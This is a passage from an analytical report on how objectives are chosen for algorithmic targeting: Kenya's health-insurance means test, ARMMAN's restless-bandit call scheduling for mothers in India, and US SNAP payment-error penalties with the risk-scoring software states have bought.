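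This is difficult to realise when the weights are secret, as they usually are. In *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries*, Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2024) looked at ten public cash programmes in East Africa that use proxy means tests and found that only one had published its full weights.

Lack of proof is a bigger obstacle to appeals. The Authority needs a formula because informal workers have no records of their income, so they also have none to support an appeal. They can correct a wrong answer on the form, but if their answers are right and the prediction is wrong, they face the same difficulty as the Jordanian families with their cars and electricity bills. Florence Atieno, who lives in a poor part of Nairobi, struggled to pay her premium while pregnant and tried the automated appeal line, which rejected her appeal without giving a reason.

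Even a successful appeal would have been little use to Peris Nduta if it had taken a month. Nduta, who washes clothes for a living in Nairobi, avoided registering until she fell and badly broke her leg. The system assessed her at 650 shillings a month, and she had to pay a year's premiums, 7,800 shillings, in advance to get her operation. Friends raised less than half of that, the hospital sent her home, and surgeons pinned the leg a week later.

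Two stories aren't enough to show how often appeals fail. The Authority could show this by publishing how many households have appealed and how many have won, but press reports of its defence don't include those figures.

Many households appear not to pay their premiums rather than appeal them. By the end of March 2026 the Authority had 4.2 million principal members in formal jobs and 12.6 million in informal work, but only 4.78 million active contributors, according to figures in allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026). If every formal member was active, fewer than 600,000 informal members were, or about one in twenty. This doesn't measure overcharging, because few informal workers joined the old fund either, and some people won't pay even a correct premium while they are healthy. But when a household objects to its bill and simply doesn't pay, it loses its cover and no appeals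 officer hears the objection.

Relying on appeals also makes the people with the least time and paperwork responsible for finding errors. The Authority told the reporters that it tries to verify some answers against government databases. It could search the same databases for wealthy households with implausibly low predictions, which would reduce inclusion errors without raising anyone else's premium.

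### The Authority's defence and the court cases

The Authority responded to the investigation on 6 May 2026, according to People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after exposé* (2026). It pointed out that the old fund charged an informal worker earning 10,000 shillings 500, or 5 per cent, and someone earning a million 1,700, or 0.17 per cent. A flat fee is hardest on the poor, and the new percentage is fairer on paper, but whether that informal worker gains depends on the prediction. She pays the minimum of 300 if the formula predicts her income correctly, but 550, more than before, if it predicts 20,000.

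The Authority also published the spread of its bills, which Bosire reports in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*. It charges 45 per cent of informal households between 300 and 500 shillings a month, and another 47 per cent between 501 and 850. Only 0.4 per cent owe more than 3,500. The Authority takes this as evidence that it isn't forcing households into high payments. By the same figures, more than half of informal households owe more than the old flat fee. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the bills match people's incomes, because a formula that pulls everyone towards the average will put most households in a few neighbouring bands whether or not they belong there. To find out, the Authority would have to measure the consumption of a sample of its members and compare it with the formula's predictions.

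The means test's stated objective is to minimise both exclusion and inclusion errors, but this doesn't specify how many of one the Authority would accept to avoid one of the other. The Authority acknowledged that no data model is flawless and promised simpler appeals and faster reviews. It also pointed to a scheme that lets informal workers pay in instalments, which would have helped Nduta more than an appeal. Nyambura (2026), in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*, adds that the Authority intends to keep refining the tool as registration brings in more data. But registration collects data on people's traits, and without new measurements of consumption the Authority would have nothing better to fit the tool's weights to.

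The courts have so far dealt with other questions. In July 2024 the High Court declared the Act unconstitutional, partly because the public had too little say in it, but the Court of Appeal suspended the ruling in September and the launch went ahead on 1 October. Petitioners later argued that charging employees on their gross pay and everyone else on an estimate was discriminatory. The High Court struck out their petition in June 2025 because the appeal and a separate case on the regulations were still pending (*Mweresa & 3 others v Social Health Authority & another*, Kenya Law, 2025). The judge called the 2.75 per cent contribution "problematic" because employees pay it on income that has already been taxed.

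*SHA under legal fire as petition questions healthcare financing framework in Kenya* (Capital FM, 2026) describes another petition, by Francis Awino, which argues that the Authority collects premiums and processes claims without clear legal power. A judge sent it to the High Court's constitutional division in Nairobi because similar cases were already pending there (Walter, 2026, *Petition on SHA legality transferred to Milimani court Human Rights Division*). In November 2026 the High Court struck down a 2 per cent fee deducted from the Authority for a health information system, and gave the government 120 days to fix it (allAfrica, 2026, *High Court Declares 2pc Hims Fee Deducted From Sha Unconstitutional*). None of these cases would require the government to say how it weighs a poor family's overpayment against a rich family's underpayment, even if it lost them all.

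After Ruto announced in July 2026 that he planned to abandon means-tested university funding, Senator Boni Khalwale urged him to apply the same reasoning to health insurance and bring back the old fund, according to allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026). The means test was still in use in November, and on the 18th Ruto told parliament that 33.7 million people had registered. On 30 November the health ministry listed cross-subsidisation and protection from high medical costs among the system's five principles, according to allAfrica's *How SHA Works* (2026). Undercharging the richest households and overcharging the poorest weakens both principles.

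### Putting a weight on each error

Dietrich and colleagues offer a way to state such a choice openly. They count each targeting error according to how poor the affected household is, using the poverty line as the reference point. If z is the poverty line, y the household's consumption and ρ the planner's aversion to inequality, the household's welfare weight is:

weight = (z / y)^ρ

A household on the line has a weight of 1, whatever the value of ρ.

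They tested this on simulated cash programmes, and in Malawi it reversed the usual ranking of the models. A machine-learning model classified about 81 per cent of households correctly, against 80 per cent for a linear regression, and explained more of the variation in consumption. But using it led to a greater loss of welfare once poor households had extra weight, mainly because of the size of the payments. A fixed budget is divided among everyone classified as poor, so when a model classifies more people as poor, each of them receives less, including the poorest.

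The same weights can be applied to the choice Khaoya described. Suppose a poor household is on 12,000 shillings, a better-off one is on 48,000, and an invented poverty line is set at 24,000. One formula charges the better-off household correctly but charges the poor one 660 shillings instead of 330. Another charges the poor household correctly but charges the better-off one 660 instead of 1,320. If a shilling to the insurer counts as much as a shilling to a household on the poverty line, the harm from overcharging is the household's weighted loss minus the insurer's gain, and the harm from undercharging is the insurer's loss minus the household's weighted gain.

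| ρ | Weight of poor household | Weight of better-off household | Harm from overcharging the poor one by 330 | Harm from undercharging the better-off one by 660 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 137 | **193** |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 330 | 330 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | **990** | 495 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.125 | **2,310** | 578 |

With these numbers, charging the better-off household correctly is the better policy only if ρ is below 1. When ρ is 3, the value researchers used to compare targeting methods in Togo and Bangladesh, overcharging the poor household does four times as much harm as undercharging the better-off one. A ministry would have to multiply the harm from each error by the number of households affected, and it might value public money more highly if hospitals were going unpaid. It would also need accurate consumption data. Dietrich and colleagues find that flaws in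 the data can account for up to half of the welfare lost through targeting errors, and an analyst who trusts the data will miss that loss.

The calculation also understates the harm of overcharging, because it assumes that the poor household pays. If a bill of 660 shillings makes the household stop paying, the insurer loses the 330 shillings it would have collected at the correct rate, and the household is left without health cover.

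## Rewarding the right outcome in health outreach: calls to mothers in India

ARMMAN, an Indian charity, runs a programme called mMitra that sends pregnant women and new mothers a recorded health message by phone each week. The messages last one or two minutes, are timed to the stage of the pregnancy or the age of the baby, and continue until the child turns one. About 90 per cent of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line. Some 22 per cent drop out within three months, which they can do simply by not listening.

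A health worker can phone a woman to explain what the messages are for, correct a wrong delivery date or change an awkward time slot. In 2023 about 20,000 women were enrolling each month, but staff could make only 1,000 calls a week. From April 2022 the charity ARMMAN chose whom to call using SAHELI ("female friend" in Hindi), a system it developed with researchers at Google and several universities. The project ran until summer 2025, and SAHELI reached more than 350,000 mothers, according to *Decisions and Deployment*, a review of the project by Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026).

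ARMMAN needed a new list of mothers to call every week, whereas a grant programme can select its recipients once. A call this week could also change who needed one next month. The objective was therefore a reward function, and the planner tries to maximise the total reward over time.

### How a restless bandit works

The team built its first model from the call records of more than 300,000 women to predict which women might stop listening (Nishtala, Madaan and colleagues, 2021, *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*). But a list of women at risk can be far longer than the staff can phone. It also doesn't show whom a call would help, because some women will stop listening whatever anyone does and others will start again by themselves.

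The researchers instead used a restless bandit, a model for repeatedly choosing which few of many people to help when people's situations can change with or without help. "Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. Each mother is an "arm", and calling her is like pulling it. She is "restless" because she can start or stop listening even in a week when nobody calls her.

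SAHELI's version has these parts:

- The state s is 1 if the mother listened this week and 0 if she didn't.
- The action a is 1 if a health worker calls her and 0 if not.
- At most K mothers can get a call each week.
- The transition probability P(s, a, s′) is the chance that a mother in state s moves to state s′ next week after action a.
- The reward R(s) equals s, so each mother earns the planner one point for every week in which she listens.

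The system needs to estimate each mother's chance of listening next week in four cases, depending on whether she listened this week and whether she gets a call. These chances are hard to estimate because most women have never had a call. For the first large trial, reported in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), Mate, Madaan and colleagues sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 groups by how their listening changed without calls. They pooled the records in each group to estimate the effect of a call. They then assigned each new woman to a group using what she had told ARMMAN at enrolment, such as her age, schooling, income, number of children and who owned the phone. Two women in the same group had the same priority if both had listened that week or both had not.

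### Thirty seconds of one message

A mother counts as listening if she hears more than 30 seconds of at least one message during the week. Verma, Singh and colleagues (2023) report in *Expanding impact of mobile health programs* that the researchers settled this definition with ARMMAN's experts. Mate and colleagues attribute the 30-second threshold to ARMMAN and put the average message at one minute, so the threshold is about half a message. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022) give the average as 115 seconds in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, which would make it about a quarter. Neither paper offers evidence that 30 seconds is enough to learn anything useful.

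The phone company already records how long each call lasts, so this definition gives ARMMAN a new measurement for every woman every week at almost no cost. The threshold also keeps a woman who answers and immediately hangs up from counting as a listener.

But the reward gives some very different weeks the same score. A woman who goes from hearing 25 seconds of a message to hearing 35 earns a full point, and she earns nothing more for hearing the whole message or a second one that week. A woman whose delivery date is recorded wrongly also earns the full point for hearing advice meant for another month of pregnancy.

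Besides the reward, the objective included limits on whom the system could choose. In pilot tests, a first call got 30 per cent of non-listeners to listen again, but a repeat call three weeks later worked for only 20 per cent. The researchers and ARMMAN's experts therefore lengthened the minimum gap between calls from three weeks to twelve. The system also skipped anyone who had heard no messages for six weeks, because many of their phone numbers were wrong or out of service.

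### Ranking mothers by what a call would change

Finding the best plan for everyone at once is impractical. With only 20 mothers, there are more than a million possible combinations of who is listening and who isn't. The Whittle index, which the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988, avoids this problem by scoring each mother separately. The planner then calls the K mothers with the highest scores.

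To find a mother's score, imagine that someone offers the planner a payment λ for each week without a call to her. If a call would do little, a small payment is enough to make the planner leave her alone. If a call would do a lot, the payment has to be large. The index is the smallest payment that makes calling and not calling equally attractive:

Q_λ(s, a) = R(s) + λ(1 − a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V_λ(s′)

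W(s) = the smallest λ for which Q_λ(s, 0) = Q_λ(s, 1)

Here Q_λ is the total reward the planner can expect from this mother after taking action a now, V_λ is the larger of the two Q values in a given state, and the sum runs over next week's possible states. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later weeks count slightly less.

If the planner looks only one week ahead and ignores discounting, the index is just the rise in a mother's chance of listening. Suppose there is one call to make, which would raise Indira's chance from 0.1 to 0.5 or Jaya's from 0.5 to 0.6.

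| Mother | Chance without a call | Chance with a call | Score if both count equally | Score if Jaya counts five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indira | 0.1 | 0.5 | **0.4** | 0.4 |
| Jaya | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | **0.5** |

Under SAHELI's reward, the call would go to Indira. If Jaya is at high medical risk and the planner weights a week of her listening five times as heavily as a week of Indira's, the call goes to Jaya instead. Her weight has to exceed four for this to happen, so at a weight of three the call would still go to Indira.

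Looking further ahead can matter just as much. Take two other mothers, Kavita and Lata, neither of whom listened this week. A call would raise each one's chance of listening next week by 0.4. Without further calls, Kavita tends to stay as she is: she has a 0.9 chance of listening if she listened the week before and a 0.1 chance if she didn't. Lata has the same chance every week, whatever she did the week before. If Δ is the rise in next week's chance, p₁ the chance that a listener continues and p₀ the chance that a non-listener returns, the effect shrinks by a factor of p₁ − p₀ each week, and over time it adds up to:

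extra weeks of listening = Δ / (1 − (p₁ − p₀))

For Kavita this is 0.4 / 0.2, or two weeks. For Lata it is 0.4 of a week, because the effect ends after the first week. A planner who looked only one week ahead would see no difference between them. Women who rarely returned unaided were common in ARMMAN's programme. Mate and colleagues estimated that 48 per cent of participants in the first trial had less than a 0.2 chance of starting again without a call. In some of their simulations, choosing whom to call by looking only one week ahead did worse than choosing at random.

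### Two trials of the call lists

That first trial began in April 2021 with 23,003 women and lasted seven weeks. Mate and colleagues randomly divided the women into three groups of about 7,668. In one, the restless bandit chose whom to call. In another, staff called women in the order they had enrolled, as charities often do. These two groups each got about 225 calls a week. The third got only the recorded messages, which the other two also kept getting.

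In the first week, all of the bandit's calls went to women who weren't listening, while 64 per cent of the calls made in order of enrolment did. Of the non-listeners called that week, 31.2 per cent of those the bandit chose were listening by week seven, compared with 13.7 per cent of those called in order of enrolment.

The main measure was the number of "engagement drops". Each week, the researchers subtracted the number of women listening that week from the number listening at the start of the trial, and added the result to a running total. Preventing one drop therefore means that one woman listens for one more week.

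By 2022 the team had a new way of training the system, called decision-focused learning. In *Case Study*, Verma, Mate and colleagues compared it with the older two-stage approach, which first predicts the transition probabilities and then selects whom to call. They split 9,000 women into three groups of 3,000. Two groups got 300 calls a week for six weeks, with a different method selecting the women in each group, and the third got none. The researchers followed everyone for another four weeks.

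| Year and method | Engagement drops prevented, compared with no calls | Reduction in drops | p-value | Calls made per drop prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, in order of enrolment | 101 | 5% | 0.74 | 15.6 |
| 2021, two-stage bandit | **622** | **32%** | 0.044 | 2.5 |
| 2022, two-stage bandit | 181 | 10% | 0.48 | 9.9 |
| 2022, decision-focused bandit | **560** | **31%** | 0.024 | 3.2 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the method had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Both winning methods did significantly better than making no calls. The 2021 bandit's advantage over calling in order of enrolment was not statistically significant (p = 0.098), and that comparison matters most to a charity deciding whether it needs the software.

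The two-stage approach also did far worse in the second trial than in the first. The trials aren't directly comparable, because the women were different and the 2022 version used a neural network instead of the 40 groups. Still, a charity that had adopted the two-stage system because of the 2021 result might have benefited much less than it expected.

### Why better predictions can produce a worse list

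Verma, Verma and colleagues (2023) say that restless bandits used in practice usually have two stages. The weakness is that the prediction stage has its own objective, to make its predicted probabilities fit past records as closely as possible for all women. An error counts as much for a woman who will never be near the top of the list as for one who might or might not get a call.

Return to Indira and Jaya, whose true gains from a call are 0.4 and 0.1, and suppose two models predict those gains.

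| | Indira's gain | Jaya's gain | Average error | Who gets the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.40 | 0.10 | | Indira |
| Model A | 0.24 | 0.26 | **0.16** | Jaya |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 | **Indira** |

With only one call to make, only the order of the two mothers' gains matters. Model B overestimates both gains but orders them correctly, while Model A's estimates are more accurate but would send the call to the wrong mother.

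Decision-focused learning trains the model on the quality of the list. The model predicts transition probabilities P, which give Whittle indices W, which give a policy π for choosing whom to call. The software then uses past records to estimate how much listening that policy would have produced, giving more weight to records in which the staff did what the policy would have done. Finally, it adjusts the model's internal weights w in whatever direction raises that estimate:

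d(listening)/dw = d(listening)/dπ × dπ/dW × dW/dP × dP/dw

Training is difficult because a slight change in an index usually leaves the top K names unchanged, which provides no information about which way to adjust. Wang and colleagues solved this by replacing the sharp cut-off with a gradual one during training, so that a mother just below it has some chance of being chosen. They also found a way to calculate how each index responds to the predicted probabilities, which made training fast enough for hundreds of mothers.

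The 2022 trial showed the same pattern as the example. The decision-focused model predicted transition probabilities less accurately than the two-stage model, with an average error of 0.31 compared with 0.25. But judged by how the women behaved during the trial, 41 per cent of those it ranked highest belonged there, compared with 22 per cent for the two-stage model. Most of its calls still went to women who, in hindsight, weren't the best choices.

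The training method can also change which women get calls. When Wang and colleagues simulated both methods on ARMMAN's earlier data, 13 per cent of the women chosen by the two-stage method had already given birth, compared with 2.8 per cent of those chosen by decision-focused learning. The researchers noticed this when they compared the lists afterwards. If ARMMAN thought advice on newborn care was especially valuable, it would have to include that in the reward, because decision-focused learning uses the reward to shape the predictions as well as the ranking.

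### From listening to health

ARMMAN wants healthier mothers and babies, and listening is a proxy for that. Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues (2024) make the case for this proxy in *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*. Earlier studies of mMitra found that its messages improved mothers' knowledge and infant care, and one randomised trial also found an effect on birth weight. SAHELI's calls get women to listen more, so it seems to follow that the calls improve health. Listening is also a much more practical target than health, because calls are planned weekly and it takes months to learn whether a baby was born healthy.

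The small size of the change weakens the argument, because the earlier studies measured the benefit of the messages themselves, while a call adds only some extra listening. *Expanding impact of mobile health programs* compares 5,000 women in SAHELI's early months with 5,000 similar women who got no calls. Engagement drops fell by 30.5 per cent, but the average woman, counting those whom nobody called, heard only about 12 more seconds of messages over three months. Among women selected for calls who later answered a survey, *Preliminary Study* estimates a gain of 7.4 seconds per message over the next twelve messages, or about a minute and a half in all.

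That survey was the team's first attempt to measure the effect on health knowledge and behaviour. It found no significant overall difference between women chosen for calls and similar women in a group that got none. The researchers then looked only at the called women whose listening had risen compared with other participants, and matched each with a woman from the group that got no calls. Across the 218 pairs, the difference in overall scores was still not significant (p = 0.13). This selection also favours the calls, since women who start listening more may have been becoming more interested in their health anyway.

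*Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and better-designed attempt. The study enrolled 34,453 women in three monthly cohorts and randomly assigned them to a group that could get calls or one that couldn't. The researchers ran the decision-focused system on both groups to compare women who got a call with women in the other group whom the system would have chosen. Interviewers who didn't know which group the women were in phoned them about three months after their due dates and completed 1,554 interviews.

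*Beyond Listenership* presents three results as significant improvements in knowledge or behaviour. The table also includes a fourth question from the same survey. Scores run from 0 to 1 and cover the first two cohorts.

| Question | Score without a call | Score with a call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you taking iron tablets after delivery? | 0.234 | 0.283 | 0.098 |
| Are you still taking calcium pills after delivery? | 0.244 | 0.306 | **0.041** |
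| What was the baby's weight at birth? | 0.766 | 0.836 | **0.008** |
| Should the baby be fed at night? | 0.982 | 0.962 | 0.103 |

If the calcium result is right, the calls led about one more woman in 16 to take the pills, which would be a good result for a short phone conversation. Calcium helps to restore bone lost during pregnancy and breastfeeding, and few women keep taking supplements after giving birth.

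The iron result is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The answers on night feeding moved the wrong way with almost the same p-value, so if the iron result counts as an improvement, they should count as a deterioration.

*Beyond Listenership* reports results for 22 of the survey's 23 questions, and only those for calcium and birth weight have p-values below 0.05. If the calls had no effect and the questions were independent, there would still be about a 30 per cent chance of two or more such results. A common correction divides 0.05 by the number of questions, here 22, and neither result meets the new threshold of 0.0023. Women who got a call scored higher on 15 of the 22 questions, but most of the differences were tiny.

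The birth weight result is also hard to interpret. Almost every woman in both groups said she knew her baby's weight (99.1% and 99.3%). The researchers scored the follow-up answer as correct if the weight was 2.5 kilograms or more, the usual cutoff for low birth weight, so a mother who accurately remembered a baby of 2.3 kilograms would get no credit. They interpreted the higher score as better knowledge, but it could equally mean that the babies were heavier, which would matter more. Nobody checked the weights against medical records. The answers about pills were also self-reported, and a woman who has just been urged to follow the programme's advice may be more likely to say that she does.

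The researchers also selected women from the two groups for interview differently. In the called group, they kept only women who had answered the health worker's call, about 77 per cent of those chosen. They could not filter the other group this way because nobody had called those women. They matched the two groups on the Whittle index, but women who answer calls from health workers may differ in ways the index does not capture. In the third cohort, they found no significant difference between the groups.

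This evidence only weakly supports the claim that SAHELI's calls change health behaviour, but doesn't disprove it. Both surveys also compared calls with no calls, so they don't show whether SAHELI's choice of mothers is good for health. To learn that, ARMMAN would have to survey both women SAHELI picked and women called in order of enrolment.

### Counting every mother equally

Even if listening does improve health, SAHELI's reward gives every mother a welfare weight of 1. A week of listening earns one point whether the woman is healthy and expecting her third child or anaemic and pregnant for the first time. The planner calls the mothers who would gain the most weeks of listening, which is like giving grants to the people whose incomes would rise most.

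Changing this would be mathematically easy. If the reward for mother i is wᵢ × s instead of s, her Whittle index is multiplied by wᵢ. Researchers have since explored using language models to write such rewards from plain requests. Finding out who is at risk is harder, because the enrolment details that the models use include age and number of children but not blood pressure or anaemia. Someone would also have to justify a weight of five rather than three, and that choice decides whether Indira or Jaya gets the call.

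One argument for equal weights is that the charity doesn't have to rank its mothers. A low rank also does limited harm, since every woman still gets the messages and can request a call by ringing and hanging up. And a woman with dangerously high blood pressure needs a clinic more than encouragement to listen to general advice. This weakens the case for giving her a large weight, but it doesn't show that her weight should equal everyone else's.

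ARMMAN wanted its calls to favour women with lower incomes and less schooling. *Expanding impact of mobile health programs* reports that the researchers checked for this after the system was running. Women with little or no formal education made up 2.8 per cent of those enrolled and 5.5 per cent of those called. For families earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month, the shares were about 30 per cent and almost 40 per cent. The calls did favour poorer women, but only because they happened to be the ones predicted to listen more if called. Nothing in the reward would preserve that pattern if the model were retrained on new data.

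Health workers may not have known how the list was made. *SAHELI for Mobile Health Programs in Maternal and Child Care* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that one told interviewers "we are targeting those who need this call the most". She was roughly right if need means being likely to stop listening, but the system had no information about who was likely to have a dangerous birth. It also skipped women who had heard nothing in six weeks. These could include some whose husbands keep the phone, even though ARMMAN's definition of a "high-risk" mother in the first survey included not owning one.

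The researchers' explanation for the third cohort raises another doubt about equal rewards. These women were already listening more than the others, and because the messages repeat the most important advice, hearing a few more may have taught them little. If that is right, a week of listening is worth less to a regular listener than to a woman who has missed most of the messages. A reward could give more points for the first few messages a woman hears than for later ones. The choice of reward may eventually affect many more women, because ARMMAN describes mMitra as a testing ground for Kilkari, the much larger message service it runs with India's health ministry.

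## When funding rules set the objective: benefit checks in the United States and Britain

ARMMAN and its researchers could choose what counted as a good week. Public agencies often have less freedom, because their funders have already tied money to a particular measure. In Kenya, officials who wanted more revenue asked whether the premium formula could have a "higher yield". In the United States, Congress has written the measure into law. From October 2027, most states with high payment error rates in food assistance will have to cover part of its cost. Several have bought software to lower their rates, and their engineers can decide how to look for the errors that Congress penalizes.

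### A price on payment errors

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), once called food stamps, helped 42.4 million people buy food in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). States decide who qualifies and for how much, but the federal government has always paid for the benefits themselves. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, makes the share of benefit costs each state pays depend on its payment error rate, the percentage of benefit money it pays out wrongly. The brackets below come from *Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

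| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs | Examples, with rates for fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | Nothing | South Dakota 2.47%, Iowa 5.34% |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% | Nevada 6.22%, West Virginia 6.69% |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% | Michigan 9.89% |
| 10% or more | 15% | Arizona 10.80%, California 10.93% |

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees SNAP, published these error rates in June 2026. The national rate was 10.62 per cent, or $10.1 billion in wrong payments (USDA, 2026). *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (Lieb, 2026) reports that nine states had rates low enough to owe nothing in the first year.

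Payments start on 1 October 2027. For the first year, a state can use its error rate from fiscal 2025 or 2026, whichever is better for it. The second year's share depends only on the 2026 rate, and each later year's share depends on the rate from three years earlier. But a state whose 2025 rate was above 13.33 per cent owes nothing until October 2028, and one above that level in 2026 owes nothing until October 2029. Congress reportedly added this delay to win over the senators from Alaska, which had the highest rate of any state, 23.15 per cent. For a year or two, a state with a 14 per cent error rate can therefore owe less than one with a 7 per cent rate.

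Because a state's bill jumps from one bracket to the next, a small reduction in errors can save it a lot of money. Nevada would owe about $50 million a year at its current rate, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will pay $19M more for SNAP this year* (2026), which implies annual benefits of about $1 billion. The state could avoid the whole bill by eliminating a little over $2 million of errors. Kelly Cantrelle, who oversees SNAP in Nevada, said that federal authorities had not explained why the threshold is 6 per cent.

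Under the older rules, the federal government could fine a state only if its error rate was high two years in a row, and the state could spend half of the fine on improving its administration. Even so, the Justice Department found in 2017 that at least three states, including Alaska and Virginia, had falsified their error data, according to the Foundation for Government Accountability (2025), which campaigns for stricter welfare rules.

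### What counts as a payment error

Each year states review a sample of about 50,000 SNAP cases across the country, and USDA checks about half of them again. The reviewers work out what each household should have received and compare it with what the household got. If B is the monthly benefit a household received and B* is the benefit it was due:

payment error rate = sum of f(B) over all households / sum of B over all households

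Here f(B) is the size of the gap between B and B*. A gap of $58 or less counts as zero if the household qualifies for SNAP. If the household doesn't qualify, everything it received counts as an error.

The error rate adds underpayments to overpayments instead of subtracting them. In an example from the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026), a state pays out $10 million, including $200,000 to ineligible households and $300,000 in overpayments to eligible ones, and underpays others by $100,000. Its error rate is 6 per cent, not 4. Most errors are honest mistakes by applicants or staff, and USDA (2025) says the rate does not measure fraud.

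An underpayment raises the error rate more than an equal overpayment does, because the formula divides by the benefits paid. Corinth imagines a state with one household that should get $300. If the state pays $400, its error rate is 100/400, or 25 per cent. If it pays $200, the rate is 100/200, or 50 per cent. Overpaying an eligible household by up to $58 lowers the rate slightly, though a state that did so on purpose would be breaking the law. Corinth says it is unclear whether Congress knows about these effects.

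The cost-sharing formula leaves out families that a state wrongly turns away. In a notice on quality control, USDA explains that reviews of households receiving SNAP count toward the payment error rate, while reviews of households whose benefits a state has denied, ended or suspended count toward a separate measure, the case and procedural error rate. The cost-sharing brackets use only the payment error rate. The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *7 USC 2025*, likewise directs its "fiscal incentives" at states with high payment error rates.

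The separate measure was 44.5 per cent nationally in fiscal 2023, according to USDA, and 49.83 per cent in Michigan a year later, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*. It counts wrong procedures, unclear notices and delays as well as wrong decisions, so a correct denial with a confusing letter can count as an error. The rates therefore don't mean that states wrongly turned away almost half of these families.

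### A lower rate with fewer eligible families

In a hypothetical state, 1,000 eligible households are each due $300 a month. Of these, 800 have steady incomes and get the right amount. The other 200 have irregular earnings, and the state overpays 50 of them by $200 and underpays another 50 by $200.

The state could demand proof of every week's earnings. Suppose 80 of the households with irregular earnings can't produce it and lose their benefits. The state was overpaying 20 of them, underpaying 20 and paying 40 correctly. Alternatively, its staff could find and correct 20 overpayments and 20 underpayments.

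| | Before | Stricter proof | Corrected payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible households receiving SNAP | 1,000 | **920** | 1,000 |
| Benefits paid per month | $300,000 | $276,000 | $300,000 |
| Payment errors | $20,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Payment error rate | 6.7% | **4.3%** | 4.0% |
| State's share of the cost | $15,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

Both policies bring the rate well below 6 per cent, but one leaves 80 eligible families without food aid. If each wrongful denial counted as an underpayment of $300, the stricter state's rate would be 13 per cent, putting it in the top bracket. Reviewers would then have to work out what each rejected household was due, which is more work than checking whether the decision was right.

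Corinth shows that adding a household lowers a state's error rate if the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is smaller than the state's current rate. In the example, errors average a third of the benefits of households with irregular earnings, so losing those households lowers the state's rate, while losing households with steady incomes would raise it. The penalty therefore gives states a reason to enrol pensioners on fixed incomes and to be wary of cleaners and drivers whose hours change every week.

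Whether states are acting on this is unclear. The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. It fell by half in Arizona, which had begun to demand more documents and check incomes more often to get its error rate below 6 per cent. If the penalty were driving the fall, the states with the most to gain from a lower rate should have lost the most households. Corinth groups states by their 2024 rates and finds an average fall of 10.3 per cent in those between 6 and 13.33 per cent (9.0 without Arizona), compared with 7.0 per cent in those below that range and 7.2 per cent in those above it. These differences are not statistically significant, but the comparison can't detect an effect that all states share. The same law also extended SNAP's work requirements, which could also have reduced the number of households.

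Older evidence is no clearer. ACLU of Mississippi's *SNAP Payment Error Rates* (2025) reports that Mississippi's procedural error rate rose from 10.2 to 16.9 per cent in 2017, just after the state tightened its checks. But the national rate rose from 23 to 29 per cent in the same year, so the new checks may have had little to do with the increase in Mississippi.

### The tools that three states have bought

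The software company SAS sells a product called Payment Integrity for Food Assistance. One of its architects, John Maynard, said that what states had once considered a "nice-to-have" had rapidly become a "must-have".

Nevada approved a $2.1 million contract in January 2026 for this product and a second service that tracks recipients' income and working hours. The SAS software scores the state's SNAP cases every month by how likely each is to contain an error and how much money is at stake. Caseworkers review the riskiest cases first. This order suits the penalty, which is based on the dollar value of errors, but a small underpayment may never get near the top of the list, even if it matters a great deal to the family.

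SAS says that caseworkers identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments from the first two months' results, but it gives no figure for underpayments. If all of these overpayments were real and large enough to count, correcting them would lower Nevada's error rate from 6.22 to about 6.1 per cent, still above the threshold. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that, according to the state, the system hasn't caused any wrongful denials or delays.

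Nevada has also begun to require proof of rent and utility costs and to review eligibility twice a year instead of once. If its rate falls, it will be hard to tell whether the software or the paperwork caused the drop. Shane Piccinini of the Food Bank of Northern Nevada warned that the paperwork would be hard for the many residents who do contract or gig work and have little proof of it.

Michigan checks cases before paying benefits, using the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), which combines AI with fixed rules to flag possible errors and inconsistencies. The tool runs on Google's Vertex AI platform, and the state says that eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March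 2026 that the tool had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and found more than $150,000 in potential errors in about 1,500 of them, as Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* reports.

Those are potential errors, and Michigan hasn't disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case wrongly. The sum is also small compared with the state's total payment errors. Michigan could owe $300 million for fiscal 2028, according to *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* (McClallen, 2026). If that bill is 10 per cent of benefits, the benefits come to about $3 billion, of which nearly $300 million would be errors. Even if every error MiCARA caught in those three months would otherwise have recurred monthly for a year, the total would be $1.8 million.

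West Virginia has no results yet. Blake reports that the state spent nearly $900,000 on the SAS product and expects it to be fully operational by early 2027. Fiscal 2026 will be over by then, so the software can't affect the state's share of costs until October 2029.

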